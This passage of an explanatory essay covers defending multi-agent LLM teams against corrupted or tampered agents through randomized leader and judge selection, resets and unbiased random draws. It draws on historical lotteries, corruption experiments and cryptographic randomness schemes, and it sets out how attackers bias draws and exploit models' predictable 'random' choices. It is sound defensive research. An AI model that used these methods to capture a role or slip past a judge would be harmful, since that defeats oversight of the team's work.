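| Permanent leader, insider planted in that position | 21 | 100% | 100% |

With new draws, the insider leads at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.9²¹), but it leads a majority, at least 11 of the 21 rounds, only about 1.4 times in a million. A permanent leader drawn once is therefore much safer if one turn is enough to do the damage, say by slipping a back door into the payment code. New draws almost eliminate the risk when an attacker needs to control most rounds, as it would to steer a long project off course without any single step looking wrong.

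In this example, new draws start to help once the harm needs five of the 21 turns, which is well under half. The insider gets at least four turns 15% of the time and at least five turns 5% of the time, while under a permanent leader the chance is 10% however many turns the harm needs. If the turns have to be consecutive, new draws already help when the harm needs three. The insider's chance of three in a row is under 2%, and a rule that nobody leads twice in a row would reduce it to zero for a lone insider.

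An attacker who can choose which agent to tamper with, and knows that agent 1 always coordinates, will tamper with agent 1. A single random draw made after the tampering cuts that agent's expected share of turns as coordinator from all of them to a tenth. Further draws change only how that tenth is spread, which can help or hurt the defense depending on how many turns the attacker needs. A permanent leader is still the worst choice against an outside attacker who has unlimited time to find and corrupt it. No single length of tenure is suitable against both an insider who needs only one turn as leader and a slow outsider, so a team that fears both would have to limit what a leader can do in one turn, for example by giving the final decision to a committee.

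Experiments with operating systems show the same difference between short and long attacks. Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, ran an application that moved at random among a pool of up to five computers with different operating systems, staying 40 to 60 seconds on each. Two real exploits worked on three of the five systems. The attacker launched them against the whole pool at once, so it didn't need to know where the application was. The attack succeeded if the attacker kept control for longer than a set time. A larger pool made the attacker more successful when that time was between one and two minutes, but less successful when it was above two minutes.

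A very brief attack succeeds if any system in the pool is vulnerable, while a very long one succeeds only if all of them are. Between these extremes, the attacker's chance of success falls each time the application moves during the attack. The first system was vulnerable with probability 3/5. Because the application always moved to a different system, the one after a vulnerable system was also vulnerable with probability 2/4. The attacker therefore had a 30% chance of two vulnerable systems in a row and a 15% chance of three.

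Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, also asked whether moves between operating systems should be random. To succeed, their simulated attacker needed the defender to use vulnerable systems for three consecutive intervals. Systems with similar code were likely to share a vulnerability. Four of the five systems were versions of Linux, and the fifth, FreeBSD, shared almost no code with them. Random moves led to a compromise in 79% of the trials, while a fixed, predictable rotation among the three least similar systems led to one in 2%. The two methods spent about the same share of time on vulnerable systems, 54% and 49%, but the fixed rotation almost never used them for three intervals in a row.

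Predictability did no harm there because the attacker struck everything at once and had nothing to predict. Such an attacker is much more like a set of insiders than an outsider hunting for the leader. For agents, the closest parallel would be a rotation that alternates between unrelated language models, so that a trick that works on one coordinator probably fails on the next. The parallel is only suggestive, because Carter and colleagues estimated shared weaknesses from shared code, and unrelated models may still have learned the same weaknesses from similar training data.

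### Corrupted agents pile up

The timing condition protects only one turn. An attacker who needs eight minutes to corrupt a judge that serves for seven is too late to affect the verdict, but now controls an agent in the pool that will eventually be drawn again. An outside attacker becomes an insider this way, and its share of turns grows with each agent it corrupts.

Suppose the attacker corrupts one more agent each round, chosen at random, and keeps all of them. It still needs 5.5 rounds on average to corrupt a hidden permanent leader. If the team redraws its leader every round, the average time until a corrupted agent leads falls to 3.7 rounds, because any agent the attacker already holds may be drawn. Redrawing nearly doubled the attacker's work when failed attempts left nothing behind, but here it gives the attacker its first turn as leader sooner. That turn lasts only one round, while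 a captured permanent leader stays captured. After ten rounds, however, the attacker controls every agent and leads every round under either method.

The remedy is to restore agents to a clean state before they serve again, so that an attack can't carry over from one turn to the next. Okhravi and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time wiping each computer while it was idle, and had the attacker relaunch its exploits every 20, 40 or 60 seconds on average. The longest stay on any one machine was 60 seconds, and attacks that needed control for longer than that never succeeded. Shorter attacks still did, because resets don't stop an attack that can finish within one turn.

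Resets also limit how far corruption can spread. If the attacker takes over one agent an hour and the team resets every agent every four hours, the attacker holds about two at a time on average and never more than about four, however long the work goes on. That is still a lot in a team of ten, which suggests that the frequency of resets deserves as much attention as the frequency of draws. Resetting an agent as soon as it does something suspicious can work even better. In another simulation by DeLoach and colleagues, the defender had a 50% chance of spotting each attempt to use a forbidden connection, and immediately wiped the machine responsible when it did. This cut successful attacks from 616 to 32 in 1,000 runs, without any scheduled moves. The simulated attacker tried every connection it could find, and a more careful one would have set off fewer alarms.

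Wiping a language-model agent means restoring its instructions, memory and tools from a trusted copy. This removes a planted instruction from the agent's own record of the conversation, but not from a shared document, which the clean agent will read again on its next turn. Wiping also doesn't fix a model that somebody tampered with before the team existed, because the trusted copy contains the tampering too.

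## Selection by lot and rotation of office among people

People who wanted honest courts, elections and audits have relied on how they chose officials and how long they let them serve. They could not restore a bribed official from a trusted copy, as they might an AI agent. We have detailed descriptions of two famous procedures, from Athens and Venice, but nobody measured how much corruption these procedures prevented. Economists and computer scientists have since tested related methods in experiments.

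### Jurors drawn on the day of the trial

In Athens in the fourth century BC, nobody knew until the morning of a trial which jurors would hear it. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes the procedure. Every juror had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his district and one of ten letters, which divided the jurors of each tribe into ten sections of about equal size. On a court day, the jurors dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each letter. An official drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner became the ticket-hanger, who hung all the tickets from that chest in the column with the same letter on an allotment machine, or kleroterion. Archaeologists have found several of these machines made of stone, with rows of slots for the tickets.

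Each machine had five columns, so a full row held five tickets. The official drew one die for each row. If it was white, all five jurors served that day, and if it was black, all five went home. To fill 50 places from 100 tickets, he used ten white dice and ten black ones. Each chosen juror then drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's color, which would expose him if he went to another. Another draw assigned the presiding magistrates to the courts. According to Aristotle, courts were drawn by lot to stop anyone from packing one with jurors of his choice. The ticket-hanger changed each time because a permanent one might have tampered with the draw.

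Suppose 6,000 jurors turned up and one court needed 500. A litigant who knew those 500 names in advance could make sure of winning by bribing 251 of them. If the 500 were drawn by lot and he bribed 251 jurors before the draw, only about 21 of those he bribed would sit in his court on average. He would have to bribe about 3,000 to expect a majority. After the draw, he had only a few hours to bribe anyone, since a trial ended on the day it began.

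A litigant who bribed a juror also couldn't check how he voted. Each juror had two bronze ballots, one pierced and one solid, and held them by the stem so that, as Aristotle explains, the litigants could not see which was which. A bribed juror could therefore take the money and vote as he liked. The litigant could still promise to pay everyone if he won, but paying thousands of men would be expensive.

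Athens had reason to take these precautions. Aristotle names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe an Athenian jury, which let him escape punishment for losing the fortress of Pylos. But no record shows how often litigants bribed jurors before or after the daily draw began, so the case for the draw rests on reasoning rather than evidence that bribery fell.

### Lots and votes in Venice

Venice used lots to help choose its head of state, the doge, who served for life. From 1268 to 1797 the election took ten rounds. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) analyzes it as if it were a computer security protocol. The voters were the members of the Great Council aged 30 or over, about 480 men in 1268. Lots reduced them to 30 and then to nine. The nine elected 40 men, who were reduced by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were reduced by lot to nine. Those nine elected 45,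 who were reduced by lot to 11, and the 11 elected the 41 men who chose the doge.

The lots made it harder to bribe the electors in advance, because nobody could predict who would be left. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the first reduction took two draws because 480 balls are hard to mix in an urn. A second draw from only 30 would make up for poor mixing in the first.

The votes made it hard for a man with hardly any support to win the office by chance. In every college but the last, each new member needed the approval of about three quarters of the electors: seven of nine, nine of 12 or nine of 11. A faction that won a bare majority of a small college by luck therefore could not fill the next one alone. An alliance of up to four smaller factions could not outvote the largest either. The final vote needed 25 of 41 electors. The odd number prevented ties like the one that held up the election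 of 1229, when there were 40 electors. Two members of the same family could not sit in the same college, so a large family couldn't pack it. Venice also sequestered the voters (Molinari, 2020, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). This made it harder to reach them once their names were known.

Mowbray and Gollmann worked out how well the protocol resists an attacker who has already corrupted part of the Great Council before the first draw, which makes it a test against insiders. They assumed two factions, one loyal to the attacker and one opposed. If both have at least 43 members, the attacker's chances depend on how many of the first nine electors it controls. With two or fewer it can't win, with three it wins 20% of the time, with five 61%, and with seven it always wins. For a large electorate, their formula gives these chances of electing the attacker's candidate:

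| Share of voters corrupted | Simple majority vote | One voter drawn at random decides | Venetian protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| 51% | 100% | 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

To be 95% sure of winning, an attacker needs just over half the voters under majority rule and about 83% of them under the Venetian protocol. But the lots also give an attacker with a minority of voters some chance of winning, while majority rule gives none. Mowbray and Gollmann recommend the protocol's general principle for computers that elect a leader, because similar machines often share a security flaw and one attack may capture most of them. Agents that run on the same language model could share flaws in the same way. If an attacker is likely to hold only a few agents, a plain majority vote is safer.

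The protocol could have been somewhat shorter. In Mowbray and Gollmann's simulations with many candidates, going from six rounds to eight clearly helped the favorites, but going to ten changed little. A seven-round version with different college sizes gives almost exactly the same probabilities as the original. Mowbray and Gollmann think the original's length served as "security theatre", a public show that the oligarchs took the election seriously. The weakest point was the person who drew the lots, at first an oligarch and from 1328 the first boy that a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. A faction could have trained a boy and placed him where the official would see him first. Digital lotteries are also vulnerable to whoever controls the draw.

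The historical record doesn't settle how well the protocol worked. Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterward. But Mowbray and Gollmann attribute the change to an earlier reform, which stopped doges from appointing a co-regent who would succeed them.

### Breaking up long relationships

Doge elections were years apart, but many officials deal with the same firms every month. A firm and an official who meet repeatedly can learn to trust each other, and rotation can break up such relationships even if everyone knows the schedule. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this in a laboratory in Bonn, after the German government had ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts.

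Participants played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds and earned an experimental currency called talers. In each round, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to nine talers. Making an offer cost the firm two talers, and an official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings from the game.

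If a firm and an official met only once, a selfish official would keep any bribe and decide honestly, so a firm that expected this would offer nothing. If they meet repeatedly, the firm can reward a corrupt decision with another bribe. Abbink compared 54 new participants, whose partners changed at random every round, with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment that used the same game.

The average bribe fell from 2.93 talers with fixed pairs to 1.65 with changing ones. Corrupt decisions fell further, from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%, because officials were also less likely to return the favor for a bribe. They rejected bribes about as often in both cases. Some corruption remained with changing pairs, even though partners couldn't recognize each other.

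Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects firms. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Under rotation, these officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions, but the share of firms that offered bribes did not change. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries more often took a bribe without returning the favor when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often.

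All these experiments concern corruption that depends on trust between two parties. In the shop team, a worker and a judge that remember each other could come to trade favors for lenient verdicts, and rotating the judge would interrupt that exchange. Rotation would do much less against two agents that somebody tampered with in advance to make them help each other, because they don't need to build trust first.

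### Who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. A factory could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, but it chose and paid each firm itself. This limited rotation did not produce honest reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. Late in the second year, independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

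The other half of the factories got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 under the old system.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so differences between auditors do not explain the result.

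Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of this came from random assignment, since every factory in the treatment group got all of the changes. Auditors in the new system already reported higher pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomize when it began.

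They also argue that each part depended on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and rechecks alone would give them only a weak reason to be honest. Random assignment alone would not have been enough either, because the old fee was well below the cost of a proper audit, and an auditor paid that fee would still have had a reason to invent the readings.

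The assignment took away each factory's power to choose a lenient auditor and dismiss a strict one. An honest regulator who picked auditors by hand could have done the same. Each factory still knew its auditor and could have tried to bribe them, but it could not predict which readings the engineers would recheck. A team of agents could copy both features by not letting a worker choose who judges its code and by having a second judge recheck a random sample of verdicts.

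### A cap on the chance of getting a paper

Large computer science conferences face a problem close to the Athenian one. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a program assigns papers so as to maximize the total match between papers and reviewers. A reviewer who has promised a friend a good review, or who wants to sink a rival's paper, can bid strategically to get it. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed to limit the chance that this works:

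P(Mᵣₚ = 1) ≤ Qᵣₚ,

where Mᵣₚ is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 otherwise, and Qᵣₚ is the highest probability the organizers allow for that pair. The limit holds whatever the reviewer bids.

The method first calculates the probabilities that give the best expected match within the caps, while respecting each reviewer's workload and the number of reviews each paper needs. It then draws an assignment that follows these probabilities. It draws the pairs together, because separate draws could give some papers too many reviewers and others none. For example, if two reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting each of two papers, the method in effect flips one coin to decide which reviewer gets which paper. For larger problems, it repeats similar steps around loops of reviewers and papers until every probability is 0 or 1.

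Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data from a 2018 machine learning conference, ICLR, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When they capped each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible match score. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for the target never got it without bidding and always got it with a dishonest bid. Under the cap, no reviewer could get the target more than half the time. For reviewers from unrelated fields, the cap sometimes slightly raised the chance of getting the target, because it spread each paper over more candidates.

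A looser cap lowers the match score less. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, set the cap at 90% and kept 99.5% of the match score for the same conference, but a dishonest reviewer could then still succeed nine times out of ten. These scores measure how well a reviewer's expertise and interests fit a paper, not the quality of the reviews, so a 9% lower score doesn't necessarily mean 9% worse reviewing. Nobody can measure the cap's benefit in a real conference either, because the organizers don't know which reviewers are cheating.

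Randomness also did little against pairs of reviewers who bid for each other's papers. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, Cui and colleagues counted 86 such pairs both in the ordinary assignment and under the 90% cap. Another method, which spread the probabilities more widely, produced 117. When they added an explicit penalty for these pairs, only one remained, and the assignment kept 97.4% of the match score.

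A cap may still make such deals harder to enforce. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models strangers who meet on social media and agree to bid for each other's papers and review them favorably. Writing a dishonest review takes effort and brings no immediate reward, so the deal lasts only if the partners can punish each other for cheating. Under random assignment, a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost. The Athenian secret ballot likewise kept a briber from knowing whether a juror had kept his word. The effect on bidding deals comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has shown it at a real conference.

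### Competence

Selection by lot ignores ability, and the Athenians partly accepted this objection. According to Aristotle, they elected their generals and the treasurer of military funds, and allowed men to hold military posts repeatedly. They chose jurors and most routine officials by lot, but also screened them. Jurors had to be over 30 and could not owe the state money. Before the leading magistrates took office, the council and a court questioned them about their parents, taxes and military service, which tested their standing and conduct more than their skill.

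Short terms limited the damage that an unfit official could do. A man could hold most civilian offices only once in his life. The chairman of the council, who kept the state seal and the keys to the temples that held the treasury, served for one night and day and could not serve again. Officials also had to submit their accounts for audit after leaving office, so a dishonest one could still be punished even if nobody had stopped him during his term.

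Modern lotteries do more to select for skill. The Gujarat experiment drew only from certified auditors, whose teams needed degrees in relevant sciences. Conferences weight the draw by expertise, and Cui and colleagues also tried assigning senior reviewers before filling the other places. In one test, this gave every paper a senior reviewer, compared with 82% of papers when the program only favored senior reviewers. It lowered the match score by only 0.2%.

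### Fairness is a different argument

People often defend selection by lot because it gives everyone an equal chance or gives minorities a share of power, but a lottery can do either without preventing corruption. If Athens had drawn its juries a year in advance, every juror would have had the same chance of serving, but litigants would have had a year to bribe them. The conference lottery limits manipulation even though it gives experts a much better chance than others.

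The two aims can conflict. Under the Venetian protocol, a faction with 30% of the voters wins 19% of the time. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* argues that such chances shared power more fairly and may have helped keep the republic stable. But if the faction is corrupt, its 19% chance of winning is a weakness in the protocol.

Lots don't guarantee fairness either. In 1528 Genoa adopted a mixture of lots, nominations and votes that was supposed to represent 28 groups of nobles equally. Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated this system with data on the nobles of the time and found it heavily biased.

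Agents that all work for one owner have no claim to equal shares of power, so the owner can favor the more capable ones in the draw, as conferences do, as long as no single agent's selection becomes too easy to predict. If the agents represent different people or companies, an unequal draw also needs a justification that those parties accept.

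## Making a draw that nobody can predict or bias

A lottery protects a group only if nobody can predict or bias its result. In Athens the man who hung up the tickets could have cheated, and in Venice a faction could have planted the boy who drew the lots. A group of agents gets its random numbers from software, and an attacker who controls that software or predicts its output regains every advantage the lottery took away. The simplest arrangement is to trust one program with the draw. The alternatives are to spread that trust among the agents, which requires extra messages and opens new ways to cheat.

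### Letting the orchestrator draw

Many agent systems have an orchestrator, a program that starts the agents and passes messages between them. It can get a random number from the operating system and use it to pick the coordinator. This takes a line or two of code, and the agents don't have to exchange any messages. If the orchestrator runs the draw fairly and keeps the result secret, an outside attacker can only guess which agent is the coordinator.

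The orchestrator then holds a fixed central position. An attacker who controls it can appoint any agent, and the results may still look random. *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau) describes a dishonest source that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The key holder can compute every future draw, but nobody else can tell the output from real randomness, so counting how often each agent has led would not expose the fraud.

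The risk of letting the orchestrator make the draw depends on what else it can do. In the shop team, it could probably rewrite the agents' instructions anyway, so trusting it with the draw adds little risk. If the agents belong to different companies, the company that runs the orchestrator would control the draw, and the others have good reason to refuse that.

Either way, ordinary code should make the draw, because language models are very bad at it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, answered 7 in 97% of the calls. If it drew the shop team's coordinator by number, it would nearly always appoint agent 7. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of the calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.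 Five other model families also favored certain numbers. Rewording the request or prescribing a step-by-step procedure hardly helped.

Newer models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. An attacker who strikes one server would escape a patrol that chose evenly at random 75% of the time. An attacker who struck the server each model inspected least would have escaped Gemini 3 Flash 96.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of the calls and server B in almost all the rest. If the four servers were candidates for a role, an attacker who corrupted C in advance would hold the role 70% of the time instead of 25%.

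The bias comes mainly from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 pairs of models by calculating the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, which avoids the noise of repeated sampling. In every pair, the instruction-tuned version was further from uniform than the version before tuning. The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range, so agents 1 and 10 would hardly ever lead. The prompt also matters. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose nearly uniformly among 21 numbers when the prompt was in English but always gave the same number when it was in Chinese. Gu and colleagues found that reordering the list of options could change the favorite, so whoever writes the list has some influence over the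 draw.

Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a choice from a list, and all but the smallest did this reliably. Models were less reliable when they wrote and ran their own code. The code usually set no starting value, or seed, for the random number generator, and the test environment then appeared to reuse a fixed one, so separate calls produced the same numbers. Telling the model to take the seed from the clock helped, but calls made at almost the same moment could still get similar results. An attacker who knows roughly when the draw took place can also find a clock-based seed by trying all the likely times.

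### Commit and reveal

If the agents don't trust one program to make the draw, they can make it together. Suppose each of the ten sends a random number to all the others, and the last digit of the total decides who leads, with 0 standing for agent 10. That digit is random as long as at least one agent picks its number at random and no other agent can react to it. But an agent that waits to see the other nine numbers before sending its own can choose the leader.

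The classic remedy, which goes back to Manuel Blum's work in the early 1980s on flipping a coin over the telephone, makes every agent commit to its number first:

1. Each agent picks a long random number and publishes its hash, a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can turn back into it.
2. When all ten hashes are in, each agent reveals its number.
3. Every agent checks the numbers against the hashes and adds them up.

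The numbers must be long. If agents chose numbers from 0 to 9, an attacker could hash all ten and see which one matches. The numbers also have to come from a proper random number generator. If the honest agents all asked their language models for a number, the attacker could guess most of the answers before anyone revealed them.

The remaining weakness is that the last agent to reveal already knows the other nine numbers, so it can work out the result before anyone else and refuse to reveal its own number if it doesn't like the result. The others can't tell a refusal from a crash, and they have to add up the remaining nine numbers or start again, either of which amounts to a second draw.

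Suppose an attacker controls two of the ten agents and one of them reveals last. An honest draw would pick one of the two 20% of the time. With the option of a second draw, the attacker fails only if both draws go against it, so its chance is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

If both corrupted agents reveal last, the attacker can withhold either number, both or neither. That gives it four results to choose from and raises its chance of getting a corrupted leader to about 59%. The group can reduce this advantage by barring any agent that fails to reveal its number from leading that round. With one corrupted agent in last place, this rule lowers the attacker's chance from 36% to 29%.

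Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, propose randomizing the order in which participants reveal, using an earlier round of commitments. In the example, a corrupted agent would come last only one time in five, and the attacker's overall chance would be about 24%. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes another remedy, in which each participant pays a deposit and loses it if they refuse to reveal. This deters an attacker only if the deposit is worth more than the role.

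The group can also prevent an agent from changing the result by withholding its number. In one method, each agent locks its number in a mathematical puzzle that takes, say, an hour to solve. If an agent refuses to reveal its number, the others solve the puzzle to recover it. The refusal still delays the result by an hour, and an attacker can use that time because it already knows the result and the others don't.

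Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe a version without commitments. The agents publish their numbers openly before a deadline, and then somebody feeds them all into a calculation that is slow even on many computers at once. If the calculation takes longer than the time allowed for submissions, the last agent can't find out how its number would affect the draw until the deadline has passed. This works even if nine of the ten agents are corrupt, but somebody has to do the slow calculation for every draw.

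Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that an attacker who controls at least half the participants can always bias a joint coin flip, by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds. Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, shows how delay functions avoid this limit. They can do so because Cleve's proof doesn't account for calculations that nobody can speed up. If most agents are honest, the group doesn't need delays. Each agent can instead split its number into shares and give one to every other agent, so that a large enough subset can rebuild the number if its owner goes silent.

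### Verifiable random functions

With a verifiable random function, each agent draws its own lot and then proves that it did so honestly. Vavilis, Niavis and Loupos (2025), in *A Fair and Lightweight Consensus Algorithm for IoT*, use such a lottery in a network of small devices. It works like this:

1. Before the draw, each agent creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
2. The group fixes a public seed for the round.
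3. Each agent applies the function to the seed and the name of the role, using its secret key. The function returns a random-looking lot y and a proof π.
4. If y exceeds a set threshold, the agent has won, and it publishes y and π.
5. The others use the agent's public key to check that y is the correct lot for this seed and role.

Only the agent can compute its lot, so nobody else knows it has won until it publishes the proof. It can't pick a better lot either, because each combination of key, seed and role has only one valid result. Including the role in the input makes the draws for coordinator and judge independent of each other.

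The number of winners varies. Vavilis and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the highest possible lot, so each device has a 10% chance of winning. In a team of ten, this would produce one winner on average, but no winner 35% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. When several devices win, a committee votes for the proposal with the highest lot. A small team could instead have every agent publish its lot and appoint the one with the highest, but this would reveal the winner to everyone.

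The agents must register their keys before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise an attacker could generate a thousand keys, test them all and register one that wins. Similarly, an attacker who can influence the seed can try different seeds until one of its agents wins. A verifiable random function therefore protects the draw only if the seed is random. Some systems derive the next seed from the last winner's output, so a winner can change the next draw by staying silent, much as the last agent to reveal can.

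The lottery also counts each key separately, even if one owner holds several. Vavilis and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no explicit protection against somebody who joins under many identities. This gap is serious for language-model agents because copying one takes almost no effort. An attacker who adds ten agents to a team of ten holds half the lots, so somebody has to control who may register.

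### Threshold beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. In a threshold beacon, the participants share one secret key so that none of them ever holds all of it. Each participant uses its piece to sign a message that contains the previous number, and any large enough subset of these partial signatures combines into the same full signature. The hash of that signature is the next random number. The blockchain Dfinity and the public beacon drand both work this way.

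Suppose any six of the shop team's ten agents can complete a signature. Then five corrupted agents can't work out the next number in advance. The draw also still goes ahead if four agents stay silent. No agent gains a second draw by withholding its part, because the result is the same whichever six contribute. But if an attacker obtains six pieces of the key, it can compute every future number, and the others may never notice. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau point out that this kind of beacon can't recover from such a breach by itself, because it never takes in new randomness.

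A team can use a public randomness beacon such as drand instead of running its own. It could announce that the number drand publishes at noon will decide who judges the afternoon's code, and every agent could then check that the draw was followed. Everyone would know the judge from noon, so this suits a group that worries more about a rigged draw than about an attack on the judge.

A group may need more than one draw. Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues proved that no Byzantine agreement protocol can be both efficient and secure against an adaptive adversary if it uses only on the order of log n bits of beacon randomness, which is enough to name just a few of the n participants.

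### Ethereum's RANDAO

RANDAO, the method Ethereum uses to choose who proposes blocks, is the best-measured example of a draw that participants can bias. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, each with one proposer, and groups 32 slots into a 6.4-minute epoch. A validator's chance of being chosen is proportional to its stake, the currency it has deposited as security.

RANDAO is a random number that each new block updates. The block's proposer signs the current epoch number with its secret key, and the system hashes the signature and mixes the hash into RANDAO with XOR, which flips some of RANDAO's bits. Only one signature is valid, so the proposer can't choose its contribution. It can only publish its block, which mixes in the hash, or skip its turn, which leaves RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines all 32 proposers of a later epoch.

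An attacker gains nothing by skipping a turn if an honest proposer comes after it, since the honest signature makes the final value unpredictable again. But an attacker that controls the last two slots can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, and can work out in advance which proposers each choice would produce. If it controls the last k slots, it can choose from 2ᵏ possible draws. It loses the reward for each block it skips.

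Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much an attacker can gain by always making the best choice. The attacker has to plan ahead, because a draw that gives it the last slots of the next epoch also gives it more choices then. For an attacker with 20% of the stake, holding just the last slot is worth about 0.9 extra blocks in the long run, so it should sometimes accept fewer blocks now to get that slot. The gains are still small. An attacker with 5% of the stake can propose 5.048% of the blocks, one with 10% can propose 10.19%, and one with 20% can propose 20.68%. The paper also cites a result that an attacker with 10% of the stake can get between 10.08% and 10.15% under lotteries based on verifiable random functions.

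Nobody seems to have manipulated the draw on a noticeable scale. Manipulation would cause extra missed blocks in the last slots of an epoch, but Alpturer and Weinberg found no significant rise there in about 18 months of data, in which proposers missed 0.95% of blocks overall.

### When a single draw matters

These averages show a much smaller effect than the jump from 20% to 36% in the example of ten agents, although both attacks rely on withholding. The effect was larger in the example because the attacker always revealed last and cared about only one result. On Ethereum, an attacker with 20% of the stake controls the last slot in only a fifth of epochs, each draw fills 32 slots at once, and skipping a block costs money.

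An attacker who needs one particular slot, and doesn't mind the cost, can gain much more than the average. With 20% of the stake, its chance of getting that slot rises from 20% to about 24%, even without any planning in earlier epochs. If it controls the last slot of the epoch that decides the draw, its chance is 36%, and if it controls the last two, 59%. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait for an epoch in which it controls at least the last two slots, which happens about once in 25 epochs, or every two hours and 40 minutes.

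If a corrupted judge in the shop team approves a back door that leaks customers' payment details, replacing the judge won't get the details back. For a decision like this, the team should look at an attacker's best chance in a single draw, which can be high even when the average gain is small.

Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, studied a related problem on Ethereum, where some blocks are worth more than others. Proposers can earn extra by choosing and ordering the transactions in their blocks. If a proposer skips its turn, some of that income may still be available to the next proposer, so an attacker who controls both slots loses less by skipping. Other schemes, such as manipulating the prices that automated lenders rely on, may be profitable only if the attacker controls several blocks in a row.

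The table shows how much more an attacker earns by manipulating RANDAO than by playing honestly. In the second column every block pays the same. In the third, 40% of a missed block's reward passes to the next block. In the fourth, a run of five or more blocks earns a bonus worth ten blocks. The last two columns give the lower of two estimates.

| Share of stake | Equal rewards | Rewards roll over | Bonus for long runs |
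|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Rollover makes little difference. The bonus doubles the gain for an attacker with 30% of the stake but hardly affects one with 10%, because the smaller attacker rarely gets five blocks in a row whatever it does. Alpturer and colleagues chose the size of the bonus as an illustration, and they note that large profits from consecutive blocks are still uncommon on Ethereum.

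Longer epochs, one of two remedies tested, reduced the attacker's gain under every reward scheme because the attacker gets fewer chances to interfere for the same number of blocks. But Ethereum announces the proposers of a whole epoch at once, so longer epochs would also give outside attackers more time to find those proposers.

The other remedy is to penalize proposers for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch. The penalty is larger for later slots and grows with the number of misses. A proposer pays about 1.1κ for missing only the last slot, 2.3κ for the last two and 9κ for all eight, where κ sets the overall size of the penalty. Alpturer and colleagues found that, for attackers with 5% to 10% of the stake, a large enough κ makes honest play about as profitable as the best manipulation. Honest validators who occasionally miss a block by accident would pay little, because most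 of their misses would fall earlier in the epoch.

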